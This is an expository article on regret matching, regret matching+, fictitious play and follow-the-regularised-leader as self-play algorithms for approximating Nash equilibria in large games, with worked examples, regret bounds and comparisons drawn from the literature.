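# Regret matching and follow-the-regularised-leader as algorithms for approximating Nash equilibria in large games

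## What does it mean to approximate a Nash equilibrium in a large game?

Regret matching and follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) are algorithms for choosing actions repeatedly. After each round, the algorithm calculates what every available action would have earned and shifts probability towards those that would have done well. Researchers use both to approximate Nash equilibria, the standard notion of stable play in game theory. They run one copy of the algorithm for each player, let the copies play one another for many rounds, and take the resulting strategies as an approximate solution. An extension of regret matching to sequential games has had its best-known success in poker, where it led to programs that beat top human professionals (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019, *OpenSpiel*).

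### Games and equilibria

In a normal-form game, all players simultaneously choose one action each, and a payoff table gives each player's reward for every combination of actions. The table below shows Row's payoffs in a game between two players, Row and Column, with two actions each. Column receives the negative of each payoff, so whatever one player wins, the other loses.

| | Column: first action | Column: second action |
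|---|---|---|
| **Row: first action** | 2 | −1 |
| **Row: second action** | −1 | 1 |

No pair of definite actions is stable here. If both players choose their first action, Row wins 2 and Column would rather have chosen the second. Once Column switches to the second, Row does better with the second too. Column then prefers the first again, Row follows, and the cycle repeats.

Randomising ends it. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's own actions, and a strategy profile $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ lists one mixed strategy for each of the $n$ players. Since the players draw their actions independently, player $i$'s expected payoff is the average of the table entries, weighted by how likely each combination of actions $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ is:

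$$u_i(x) = \sum_{a} u_i(a) \prod_{j=1}^{n} x_j(a_j).$$

A strategy profile, which gives one strategy for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. John Nash introduced the idea in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), where he proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise over their actions.

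*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gives a condition that makes small games easy to solve by hand. In equilibrium, a player gives positive probability only to actions that earn the maximum against the other players' strategies, so a player who mixes two actions must earn the same from both. Suppose Column plays the first action with probability $q$. Row's first action then earns $2q - (1-q) = 3q - 1$, and Row's second earns $-q + (1-q) = 1 - 2q$. The two are equal when $q = 2/5$. The table is symmetric, so the same calculation for Column, with Row playing the first action with probability $p$, gives $p = 2/5$. Row's expected payoff in this equilibrium is $3 \times 2/5 - 1 = 1/5$, which is the value of the game. Row can secure at least 1/5 on average however Column plays, and Column can prevent Row from averaging more.

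In the 1951 paper, Nash also solved a three-player poker game with one-card hands, and remarked that anything much more complex "might only be feasible using approximate computational methods".

### How far a profile is from equilibrium

The usual target of such methods is an ε-Nash equilibrium, a profile from which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. To find out how small an ε a given profile achieves, one takes each player in turn, holds everyone else fixed (the notation $x_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of all players except $i$) and computes the most that player could gain:

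$$\delta_i(x) = \max_{a_i} u_i(a_i, x_{-i}) - u_i(x).$$

Checking single actions is enough to find the most a player could gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs, because a mixture earns a weighted average of what its actions earn and cannot beat the best of them. The Nash gap is the sum of these maximum gains over all players. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

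Under uniform play in the game above, each player chooses each action half the time. Row's expected payoff is $(2 - 1 - 1 + 1)/4 = 1/4$. By switching to the first action, Row would earn 1/2, a gain of 1/4. Column, who loses 1/4 on average, would break even by switching to the second action, also a gain of 1/4. Uniform play is therefore a 1/4-Nash equilibrium with a Nash gap of 1/2.

This quantity has several names in the literature, and some of the names refer to more than one quantity. Lanctot and colleagues call the sum "NashConv" and the sum divided by the number of players "exploitability". In *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent*, Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues (2021) use the term "average deviation incentive", although they work with the sum rather than the average. For two-player zero-sum games, Farina (2024) uses "saddle point gap" in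 *Learning in games*, while other authors call it the "duality gap".

The term "exploitability" causes the most trouble. It traditionally applied only to two-player zero-sum games, as *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes, and authors have since extended it in different ways. *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization* (2026) uses it for the average gain, while *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (Gemp, Marris and Piliouras, 2023) and *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) use it for the largest single gain. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses it for the sum of the gains and also defines an ε-Nash equilibrium by that sum, so uniform play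 in the game above would count only as a 1/2-Nash equilibrium.

Two profiles of the running game show how the numbers come apart:

| Profile | Row's gain | Column's gain | Sum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play uniformly | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Row plays uniformly, Column plays (2/5, 3/5) | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1/5 |

All three measures are zero at exactly the same profiles, so the choice between them affects how good an approximation looks but not what counts as an equilibrium. An average gain of ε guarantees only that no single player gains more than $n$ times ε, as *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states. With seven players, an average of 0.01 allows one player to gain 0.07. The size of the gap also depends on the scale of the payoffs. Gemp, Marris and Piliouras assume payoffs between 0 and 1, and rescaling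 the running game to that range reduces the gap at uniform play from 1/2 to 1/6 without any change in the players' behaviour.

In complicated games, the reported gap may be an estimate. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* describes a typical compromise, in which a learning algorithm with a limited budget searches for a profitable deviation for each agent, and simulated play is used to estimate the gain. The paper calls the sum of these estimated gains approximate NashConv and does not treat it as a certificate of an ε-Nash equilibrium. That caution is right, because a search that misses the best deviation makes a profile look closer to equilibrium than it is.

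### Kinds of games

The running example is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning the two payoffs add up to zero in every cell. In such games, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, as Nash observed in 1950. If Row plays a strategy from one equilibrium and Column plays a strategy from another, the pair is still an equilibrium. We can therefore call a strategy good for Row without specifying which equilibrium Column's strategy comes from.

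Both properties can fail in general-sum games, where the players' payoffs can add up to anything. If Column receives the same number as Row in the same table, instead of its negative, the game has three equilibria. Both players choosing the first action is worth 2 to each, both choosing the second is worth 1 to each, and the old mixture of 2/5 and 3/5 is worth 1/5 to each. If Row aims for the first equilibrium and Column for the second, both get −1. Finding even one equilibrium is also harder in general-sum games, and computer scientists know of no algorithm that does it efficiently in every case.

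The shared-payoff version is also a simple potential game. In a potential game, there is a single function of all the players' actions that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches action. Here the function is the payoff table itself, but players in a potential game can also have different payoffs.

An extensive-form game is a tree of successive moves by the players and by chance, with payoffs at the ends of the branches. When information is hidden, as in poker, a player cannot tell some points of the tree apart and must use the same strategy at those points.

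### Why size matters

If $n$ players have $m$ actions each, there are $m^n$ combinations of actions, and each combination has one payoff per player. The full payoff table therefore holds $n \times m^n$ numbers, which is eight for the running game.

Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues worked with a much larger example based on Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. In their version, each player chooses one of 21 trained bots to play for them. That gives $21^7$ outcomes, about 1.8 billion, and 12.6 billion payoffs, which take up roughly 50 gigabytes. Filling the table is harder than storing it, because each entry is a win rate that can only be estimated by having the bots play. Gemp and colleagues calculate that 150 games per outcome would put each estimate within 0.015 of the truth with 95% probability. For all the outcomes, that comes to about 270 billion games. Because the seven seats are interchangeable,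 the table has only 888,030 distinct entries, but those still require more than 100 million games.

Most of the growth in a game's size comes from the number of players. The developers of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had to solve a two-player game with 888 actions per player. That game has fewer than 800,000 outcomes, and current solvers can solve it in seconds. With seven players, it would have about $4 \times 10^{20}$ outcomes, and the developers estimated that solving it naively would take longer than the current age of the universe.

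Checking a candidate answer also takes a lot of computation when the table is large. In the 21-bot game, computing an action's exact expected payoff for one player requires averaging over every combination of the other six players' choices, about 86 million in total. An algorithm for games of this size needs to use only a small part of the table at a time, for instance payoffs from sampled play.

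### Regret and self-play

Algorithms that learn from repeated play can meet that requirement, because their updates use only how each action would have done against what the other players just did. The yardstick for such an algorithm is regret. Let $x^t$ be the profile that the players use in round $t$. After $T$ rounds, player $i$'s regret is

$$R_i^T = \max_{a_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(a_i, x_{-i}^t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(x^t).$$

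The first term is what the player would have earned by using the best single action in every round against the strategies the others actually played. The second is what the player did earn. If both players in the running example play uniformly for 100 rounds, Row earns 25 in expectation but would have earned 50 by always playing the first action. Row's regret is therefore 25, or 1/4 per round, and would still be 1/4 per round after a million rounds of uniform play.

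A no-regret algorithm is an update rule whose average regret per round, $R_i^T / T$, goes to zero (or below) as $T$ grows, whatever the other players do. The guarantee has to hold even against opponents who adapt to the algorithm, so it still holds when those opponents are learning too.

Self-play turns the guarantee into a method of computation by running a separate copy of a no-regret algorithm for each player. In each round, every copy chooses a mixed strategy, receives the payoffs that its player's actions would have earned against the other players' strategies, and updates. The output is usually each player's average strategy, the mean of all the strategies that player used. Farina shows that in a two-player zero-sum game, the Nash gap of the two average strategies is at most the sum of the two players' average regrets, so the gap shrinks to zero as those regrets do.

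With general payoffs or more players, no-regret play leads to something weaker, a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution $\mu$ over combinations of actions such that, for every player $i$ and every action $a_i'$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}\left[u_i(a)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}\left[u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\right].$$

In other words, no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others follow $\mu$. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies this condition, but its players randomise independently, whereas under $\mu$ their actions may be correlated. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a tutorial on regret minimisation, illustrates the difference with two drivers at a crossing. A driver who stops gets 0, one who goes while the other stops gets 1, and if both go they crash and each gets $-5$. A traffic light that picks one driver at random to go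 while the other stops is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which each driver gets 1/2 on average, and no pair of independent mixed strategies can reproduce it.

If we pick one of the $T$ rounds of self-play at random and have all players draw their actions from the strategies they used in that round, the resulting distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error no larger than the highest average regret among the players. Averaging each player's strategies separately loses the coordination between players. Suppose the two drivers take turns, one going in odd rounds and the other in even rounds. Neither has any regret, since always going would have meant a crash every second round and always stopping would have earned nothing. Yet each driver's average strategy is to go half the time, and if both follow it independently, they crash a quarter of the time and lose 1 each on average.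 Either could gain 1 by always stopping, so the Nash gap is 2. Outside two-player zero-sum games, low regret alone does not show that the average strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium, so one has to compute or estimate their gap separately.

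## How does regret matching work?

Regret matching (RM) keeps a running total for each of a player's actions. The total is how much more the player would have earned so far by choosing that action in every round. In the next round, the player chooses only among actions with positive totals, each with probability proportional to its total.

For a player with $m$ actions, round $t$ goes as follows.

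1. The player uses the mixed strategy $x^t$ and observes the payoff $u^t(a)$ that each action $a$ would have earned against the strategies the other players used in that round.
2. The player subtracts the payoff obtained, which gives each action's new regret: $g^t(a) = u^t(a) - \sum_b x^t(b)\,u^t(b)$.
3. The player adds the new regret to the action's running total: $r^t(a) = r^{t-1}(a) + g^t(a)$. All totals start at zero.
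4. The player computes the next strategy from the positive totals, where $[z]_+$ stands for $z$ if $z$ is positive and for zero otherwise:

$$x^{t+1}(a) = \frac{[r^t(a)]_+}{\sum_b [r^t(b)]_+}.$$

A player with total regrets of 3, 1 and −5 for three actions would use the first action three quarters of the time, the second a quarter of the time and the third never. If no total is positive, the formula would divide by zero, so the player may use any strategy, usually the uniform one.

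In the running example, suppose Row and Column both start with uniform play. Column earns −1/4 in the first round, but would have earned −1/2 by playing the first action and 0 by playing the second. Column's regrets are therefore −1/4 for the first action and 1/4 for the second. Only the second is positive, so Column plays the second action with certainty in round two.

After $T$ rounds, the largest total equals the player's regret $R^T$. RM is therefore a no-regret algorithm if its positive totals grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

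### Where the rule comes from

The proportional formula solves a problem about games with vector payoffs. In *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, Blackwell (1956) considered a repeated game in which each round yields a vector of numbers instead of a single number, and asked when a player can steer the average vector into a given target set, whatever the opponent does. For a closed convex target, this is possible if and only if, for every half-space (the region on one side of a flat boundary) that contains the target, the player has a mixed strategy that keeps the expected payoff vector inside that half-space against every opponent.

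Blackwell's proof also gives a method. The player finds the point in the target nearest to the current average payoff, then takes the half-space that touches the target at that point and excludes the average. Playing a strategy that keeps the next payoff inside this half-space moves the average towards the target.

Farina (2021), in *Blackwell approachability and regret minimization on simplex domains*, shows how RM follows. Let the payoff vector be the list of new regrets, and let the target be the set of vectors with no positive entry. The nearest point of the target comes from setting the positive totals to zero, so the gap between the totals and the target is the vector of positive parts, $p(a) = [r(a)]_+$. (Working with totals instead of averages changes the length of this vector but not its direction.) The half-space consists of the vectors $z$ with $\sum_a p(a) z(a) \le 0$, and for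 the new regrets this sum is

$$\sum_a p(a)\,g(a) = \sum_a p(a)\,u(a) - \Big(\sum_b p(b)\Big) \sum_a x(a)\,u(a).$$

The player has to choose $x$ before knowing $u$. The RM formula, $x(a) = p(a) / \sum_b p(b)$, makes the two terms on the right cancel for every possible $u$.

Hart and Mas-Colell introduced the name "regret-matching" in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), where they proposed it as a model of how people might adapt their play. Unlike the procedure above, their main procedure keeps a separate regret for each pair of actions. For actions $j$ and $k$, this is how much better the player would have done, on average, if they had played $k$ instead each time they played $j$. If the player's last action was $j$, they switch to $k$ with probability equal to that regret (or zero, if it is negative) divided by a constant $\mu$, and otherwise repeat $j$.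 The constant must be large enough that the player always has some chance of repeating $j$.

The result requires that inertia. Hart and Mas-Colell give the example of two players who want to coordinate on one of two actions but start on different ones. If both switch whenever the other action has positive regret, they swap actions every round and never coordinate.

When all players follow the procedure, the frequencies with which they play each combination of actions converge to the set of correlated equilibria. These are stricter than coarse correlated equilibria because, when each player receives a recommended action drawn from the joint distribution, no player gains by switching even after seeing the recommendation.

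Hart and Mas-Colell (2012) recall in *Simple Adaptive Strategies* that they began with an auxiliary two-player zero-sum game whose solutions are the correlated equilibria of the original game. Running a known learning method on the auxiliary game worked, but it required all the original players to coordinate their moves. After many modifications, they arrived at a rule that each player could follow separately.

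Solvers use a simpler procedure, which Hart and Mas-Colell describe in the discussion section of their 2000 paper. It keeps one total per action and uses the proportional formula above. With 21 actions, as in the Diplomacy example, the player stores 21 numbers instead of 420 and doesn't have to choose a constant. The simpler procedure also guarantees that the player's average regret vanishes against any opponents. The main procedure lacks this guarantee, and opponents who know that a player is using it can keep some of that player's pairwise regrets positive.

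In general, self-play with the simpler rule leads only to coarse correlated equilibria, but this is not a drawback in two-player zero-sum games. Solvers also usually work with the expected payoffs of mixed strategies, whereas Hart and Mas-Colell's players sample actions. Without sampling, a run of RM from a given starting point is deterministic.

### Why the regret stays small

The cancellation in Blackwell's argument also gives a short proof that RM has no regret. Farina's 2024 lectures include a version of it. Suppose the payoffs of a player's actions never differ by more than 1 within a round, and let $p^t$ be the vector of positive parts of the totals after round $t$.

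The new regrets measure each action against the average payoff under $x^t$, so their own average under $x^t$ is zero. Since $x^t$ is proportional to $p^{t-1}$, it follows that $\sum_a p^{t-1}(a)\, g^t(a) = 0$. Geometrically, the vector of new regrets is at a right angle to the vector of positive totals. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths add:

$$\|p^t\|^2 \le \|p^{t-1} + g^t\|^2 = \|p^{t-1}\|^2 + \|g^t\|^2 \le \|p^{t-1}\|^2 + m.$$

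The first step is an inequality because $p^t$ leaves out negative totals, which can only make it shorter. The last step holds because each of the $m$ new regrets lies between −1 and 1. The squared length starts at zero and grows by at most $m$ per round, so after $T$ rounds it is at most $mT$. No single total can exceed the length of the whole vector, and therefore

$$R^T = \max_a r^T(a) \le \|p^T\| \le \sqrt{mT}.$$

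The average regret per round is at most $\sqrt{m/T}$, which goes to zero as $T$ grows. The proof does not depend on where the payoffs come from, so the bound holds against any opponents.

Because the new regrets are at right angles to the existing totals, only the squares of the lengths add, and the length of the total grows like $\sqrt{T}$. If the new regrets could point in the same direction as the existing totals, the lengths themselves would add, and the total could grow in proportion to $T$.

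*Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) states that the bound becomes $L\sqrt{mT}$ when payoffs have range $L$ instead of 1. Farina gives $\sqrt{mT}$ for payoffs between −1 and 1, but that interval has range 2, so the argument gives only the weaker bound $2\sqrt{mT}$. For example, if two actions pay 1 and −1 and the player starts on the worse one, the regret after one round is 2, which exceeds Farina's bound of $\sqrt{2}$.

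In the running game, payoffs range from −1 to 2, so $L = 3$, and the bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.01 only after 180,000 rounds. With 21 actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, it takes 210,000 rounds. Both figures assume the worst case, in which the opponent tries to cause as much regret as possible.

### Resetting negative totals

Under RM, an action that does badly for a long time builds up a large negative total regret. If circumstances change and the action becomes the best one, the player still does not play it until enough good rounds have cancelled out the bad ones.

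Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, removed this delay with a small change. Tammelin, whom *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes as a hobbyist scientist, introduced regret matching+ (RM+), which resets every negative total to zero at the end of each round:

$$q^t(a) = \left[q^{t-1}(a) + g^t(a)\right]_+.$$

The player then mixes in proportion to the totals $q^t(a)$, exactly as before, and plays uniformly if they are all zero.

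In the running game, the difference between RM and RM+ appears within three rounds. Both players start from uniform play and update simultaneously, each responding to the other's strategy from the previous round. The two rules produce the same play in the first two rounds. In round one, Row's new regrets are 1/4 and −1/4, and Column's are −1/4 and 1/4, so in round two Row plays the first action and Column the second. Column wins 1 but would have lost 2 with the first action, so the first action's new regret is −3 and the second's is 0. Column's totals are now (−3.25, 0.25) under RM and (0, 0.25) under RM+.

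Row's second action would have done better against Column's second action, so in round three Row plays its second action with probability 7/8 under RM and 8/9 under RM+. Column still plays its second action, which now loses 0.75 under RM and 0.78 under RM+. Its first action would have earned 0.63 and 0.67 respectively. Column's regret for not playing its first action therefore grows by 1.375 under RM and 1.44 under RM+. These increases are almost the same, but the totals they are added to are very different.

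| After round | Column's totals, RM | Next probability of first action, RM | Column's totals, RM+ | Next probability of first action, RM+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.25, 0.25) | 0 | (0, 0.25) | 0 |
| 2 | (−3.25, 0.25) | 0 | (0, 0.25) | 0 |
| 3 | (−1.875, 0.25) | 0 | (1.44, 0.25) | 0.85 |
| 4 | (0.125, 0.25) | 0.33 | (1.74, 0) | 1 |

In round four, Row plays the second action with certainty under both rules. Column still plays the second action under RM and loses 1, but wins about 0.70 under RM+. RM+ responds faster but not more accurately. It raises Column's probability of playing the first action from 0 to 0.85 and then to 1, while the equilibrium probability is 2/5. Both players keep overshooting at first, which is one reason to output the average strategy.

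When payoffs change, RM can take as many rounds to respond as it played before the change. For example, a player might have two actions whose payoffs are (0, 1) for 100 rounds and then (1, 0) for the next 100. Starting from uniform play, RM switches to the second action after one round, and the first action's cumulative regret falls to −99.5 by round 100. It then rises by 1 per round but stays negative through round 199, so the player uses the second action for all of the last 100 rounds and earns nothing in them. Under RM+, the first action's cumulative regret is zero when the payoffs change. The player puts probability 2/3 on that action after one more round and plays it with certainty after two.

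Yet RM's regret over the 200 rounds is only 1/2, because the player earned 99.5 and always playing either action would have earned 100. Ordinary regret does not reflect the failure because it compares the player only with fixed actions. Tammelin and colleagues therefore compare the two rules by tracking regret, which measures the player against the best sequence of actions with a limited number of changes. They prove that RM+ has regret of at most $kL\sqrt{mT}$ against sequences that change action up to $k - 1$ times. RM can have tracking regret proportional to $T$ even with one change, as in this example.

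RM+ has the same guarantee as ordinary regret matching. The right-angle proof also applies to the totals $q^t$, so they stay below $\sqrt{mT}$ when payoffs have range 1. Resetting a total can only raise it, so each total is at least as large as the true cumulative regret, and a bound on the totals also bounds the regret. *Blackwell Approachability and Regret Matching* (Kroer, 2020) uses this observation to prove the bound.

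In self-play, the payoffs change whenever another player's strategy does, so a faster response ought to help. The experimental support comes mainly from poker. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) runs a copy of RM at each decision point of a sequential game, and Tammelin tested RM+ in a version of it called CFR+. In one-card poker, CFR+ needed fewer than a tenth as many iterations as the fastest ordinary version of CFR tested. That comparison does not isolate RM+, because CFR+ also gives later iterations more weight in the average. Tammelin and colleagues made the two changes one at a time in Rhode Island hold'em, a small poker game. RM+ alone improved on CFR, and adding the weighting improved the results further.

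The equal bounds for RM and RM+ are therefore a poor guide to how the two compare in practice. In *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) also prove an exponential gap in favour of RM+ for potential games.

### Why there is no learning rate to set

Many learning algorithms have a learning rate, a number that sets how strongly they react to past payoffs. If it is too high, the strategy swings about, and if it is too low, learning takes too long. RM and RM+ have no such number because the size of the totals does the same job. Let $S$ be the sum of the RM+ totals before a round. The totals are then $S$ times the current strategy, and the update amounts to

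$$x^{t+1}(a) \propto \left[x^t(a) + \frac{g^t(a)}{S}\right]_+.$$

The new regrets move the strategy by a step of size $1/S$. In the third round of the example, Column's totals summed to only 0.25, so a new regret of 1.44 moved the first action's probability from 0 to 0.85. If the totals had been (0, 25), the same regret would have moved it to about 0.05.

*Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) treats the length of the vector of positive totals as the inverse of a learning rate, and shows that this length never shrinks under RM and RM+. This is again because of the right angle. A step at a right angle to a vector cannot bring its endpoint closer to the origin, and resetting negative totals does not undo this. The case with no positive totals can therefore arise only at the start of a run, before any total has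 become positive. Since the length is at most $\sqrt{mT}$, the steps need not shrink faster than in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, the usual schedule for gradient methods. The steps stay larger when regrets accumulate more slowly than in the worst case.

With this automatic adjustment, the strategy can jump from one extreme to another while the totals are small. Algorithms with a well-chosen learning rate move more smoothly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the jumps are part of what makes RM effective in practice, and note that an earlier variant built to move smoothly performed worse. In versions of RM+ that also predict the next payoffs, the length can shrink, which destabilises play. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching*, from November 2026, analyses a predictive variant designed to avoid this, again taking the inverse length as the effective step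 size.

Rescaling the payoffs doesn't change the strategies either. If every payoff is 100 times larger, so are the regrets and their totals, and the ratios between totals stay the same. Column's totals after two rounds of RM would be (−325, 25), and Column would still play the second action. Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs doesn't change the regrets, because the constant cancels when the player subtracts the payoff obtained. Each player's payoffs can also be on a different scale. Scale invariance requires totals that start at zero, since any other starting values would count for less when payoffs are large and for more when they are small. Hart and Mas-Colell's main procedure is not scale-invariant, because the constant $\mu$ stays fixed while the regrets grow with the payoffs.

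Scale invariance is convenient in large games, where the range of payoffs may be unknown in advance. Some researchers have proposed that it also explains why RM and its variants solve games so quickly. Zhang and colleagues tested a gradient method whose learning rate adapts to its own prediction errors, and on most of their benchmark games it did about as well as their new variant of RM+. This suggests that the RM formula may matter less than the self-adjusting steps.

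## How does follow-the-regularised-leader work, and how is it related to regret matching?

Regret matching (RM) spreads probability over every action with positive total regret. A simpler rule puts all the probability on the action with the highest total regret, the one that would have earned the most so far. Researchers in online learning call this rule follow-the-leader. Game theorists call it fictitious play when all players use it, as George Brown proposed in 1951. Follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) adds a penalty that keeps the player from committing fully to the leading action.

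### Playing the best action in hindsight

A short sequence of payoffs from Farina shows why the penalty is needed. The player has two actions and picks the first when they are tied.

| Round | Totals before the round | Action played | Payoffs in the round | Player earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | first | (0, 1/2) | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1/2) | second | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1/2) | first | (0, 1) | 0 |
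| 4 | (1, 3/2) | second | (1, 0) | 0 |

The last two rows then repeat, with the totals growing. After 100 rounds the player has earned nothing, while always playing the first action would have earned 50. The regret stays at 1/2 per round.

Breaking ties differently would not help because, as Orabona (2019) points out in *Online Learning*, an opponent who can predict an action can always make it a bad choice. Any rule that commits to one action in every round has this weakness, so a no-regret algorithm has to play mixed strategies.

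Fictitious play still solves two-player zero-sum games, because the opponent follows the same rule instead of exploiting it. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the Nash gap after $t$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. It does so in rock-paper-scissors, where, with a fixed rule for ties, both players repeat one action for 1 round, the next for 3, the next for 5, and so on.

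The conjecture is false. An early counterexample relied on breaking ties in the most harmful way, but *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives one with no ties after the first round. It links three copies of rock-paper-scissors in a game with ten actions per player. Play moves from one copy to the next, each copy cancels progress in the others, and the gap shrinks only at a rate of $t^{-1/3}$.

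Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended this to a family of games and checked the proof in Lean. For every whole number $k \ge 2$, they constructed a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ actions per player in which the gap shrinks like $t^{-1/k}$. With $k = 8$, each player has 76 actions, and halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many at a rate of $1/\sqrt{t}$.

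### Adding a regulariser

Let $U^t(a) = \sum_{s=1}^{t} u^s(a)$ be the total that action $a$ would have earned in the first $t$ rounds. FTRL chooses the next strategy by solving

$$x^{t+1} = \arg\max_{x} \left\{ \sum_a x(a)\, U^t(a) - \frac{1}{\eta}\, \psi(x) \right\}.$$

The regulariser $\psi$ is a penalty that, in the standard versions, is lowest when the player mixes all actions equally and highest when the player commits to one. The number $\eta > 0$ is the learning rate. When $\eta$ is close to zero, the penalty dominates and the player barely moves from the uniform strategy. As $\eta$ grows without limit, the penalty vanishes and the rule becomes follow-the-leader.

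FTRL would produce the same strategy if it used RM's total regrets $r^t(a)$ instead of the total payoffs $U^t(a)$. An action's total regret is its total payoff minus what the player has earned, and subtracting the same amount for every action does not affect the maximisation. FTRL and RM therefore start from the same information and differ in how they turn it into probabilities.

The most common regulariser is the negative entropy, $\psi(x) = \sum_a x(a) \ln x(a)$. To solve the maximisation, we introduce a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that the probabilities add up to one, and set the derivative with respect to each $x(a)$ to zero:

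$$U^t(a) - \frac{1}{\eta}\big(\ln x(a) + 1\big) - \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $x(a)$ gives $e^{\eta U^t(a)}$ times a factor that is the same for every action. Dividing by the sum removes this factor:

$$x^{t+1}(a) = \frac{e^{\eta U^t(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\eta U^t(b)}}.$$

This is the multiplicative weights algorithm, also known as Hedge or exponentiated gradient. With a constant learning rate, the algorithm multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\eta u^t(a)}$ every round and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Every action keeps a positive probability, however badly it has done.

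Another common choice is half the squared Euclidean length, $\psi(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a x(a)^2$. Completing the square shows that the player should then choose the probability distribution closest to the vector $\eta U^t$. To find this projection, one subtracts the same number $\tau$ from every entry and replaces negative results with zero:

$$x^{t+1}(a) = \left[\eta\, U^t(a) - \tau\right]_+,$$

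where $\tau$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Finding it requires a short computation, which takes on the order of $m \ln m$ steps for $m$ actions. Unlike multiplicative weights, this version can drop an action completely.

The table applies these rules to a player whose total regrets for three actions are 3, 1 and −5.

| Rule | Learning rate | First action | Second action | Third action |
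|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret matching | none | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Multiplicative weights | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.0003 |
| FTRL, Euclidean | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| FTRL, Euclidean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### The regret bound

A player using FTRL would have very little regret if they could see each round's payoffs before choosing a strategy. In round $t$, they would play $x^{t+1}$, which already takes that round into account. The real player has to play $x^t$, which is based only on earlier rounds. Farina uses this comparison to split the real player's regret into two parts.

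The first part of the regret comes from regularisation. The penalty keeps even the player with foresight from always playing the best action, which adds at most the range of $\psi$ divided by $\eta$ to the regret. The negative entropy ranges from $-\ln m$ at the uniform strategy to 0 at a single action, so this part is at most $\ln m / \eta$.

The second part is the loss from choosing a strategy before seeing the round's payoffs. In each round, it equals what $x^{t+1}$ would have earned minus what $x^t$ earned, which is small if the strategy moves little. Under FTRL, the movement in one round is at most proportional to the learning rate and to the size of the payoffs. Follow-the-leader has no loss from regularisation, but in the alternating example it switches actions every round, which adds 1 to the second part each time.

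With Orabona's constants, the bound for multiplicative weights is

$$R^T \le \frac{\ln m}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a |u^t(a)|^2.$$

Adding a constant to every payoff in a round changes neither the strategies nor the regret. If the payoffs have range $L$, we can therefore centre them so that none exceeds $L/2$ in absolute value. The bound becomes $\ln m/\eta + \eta L^2 T/8$.

A higher learning rate lowers the first term and raises the second. The numbers below are for 21 actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds.

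| Learning rate | Cost of regularisation | Cost of being late | Bound on total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 609 | 6 | 615 |
| 0.05 | 61 | 62 | 123 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 625 | 631 |

The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln m / T}\,/L$. The bound is then

$$R^T \le L\sqrt{\frac{T \ln m}{2}},$$

so regret grows in the order of $\sqrt{T \log m}$. This choice of $\eta$ requires knowing the number of rounds in advance. A learning rate that falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ avoids this and gives a bound of the same order.

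RM's bound is $L\sqrt{mT}$, which grows much faster with the number of actions than the bound for multiplicative weights. To guarantee an average regret of 0.01 with 21 actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, multiplicative weights needs about 15,200 rounds and RM needs 210,000. In the running game, the same guarantee takes about 31,200 rounds for multiplicative weights and 180,000 for RM.

The difference becomes enormous when a sequential game is written as a single table. A player with 100 yes-or-no decisions has $2^{100}$ complete plans, and each plan is one action in the table. That number's square root is about $10^{15}$, but its natural logarithm is about 69. Updating every plan separately would still be impossible, so the bound alone does not provide a practical algorithm.

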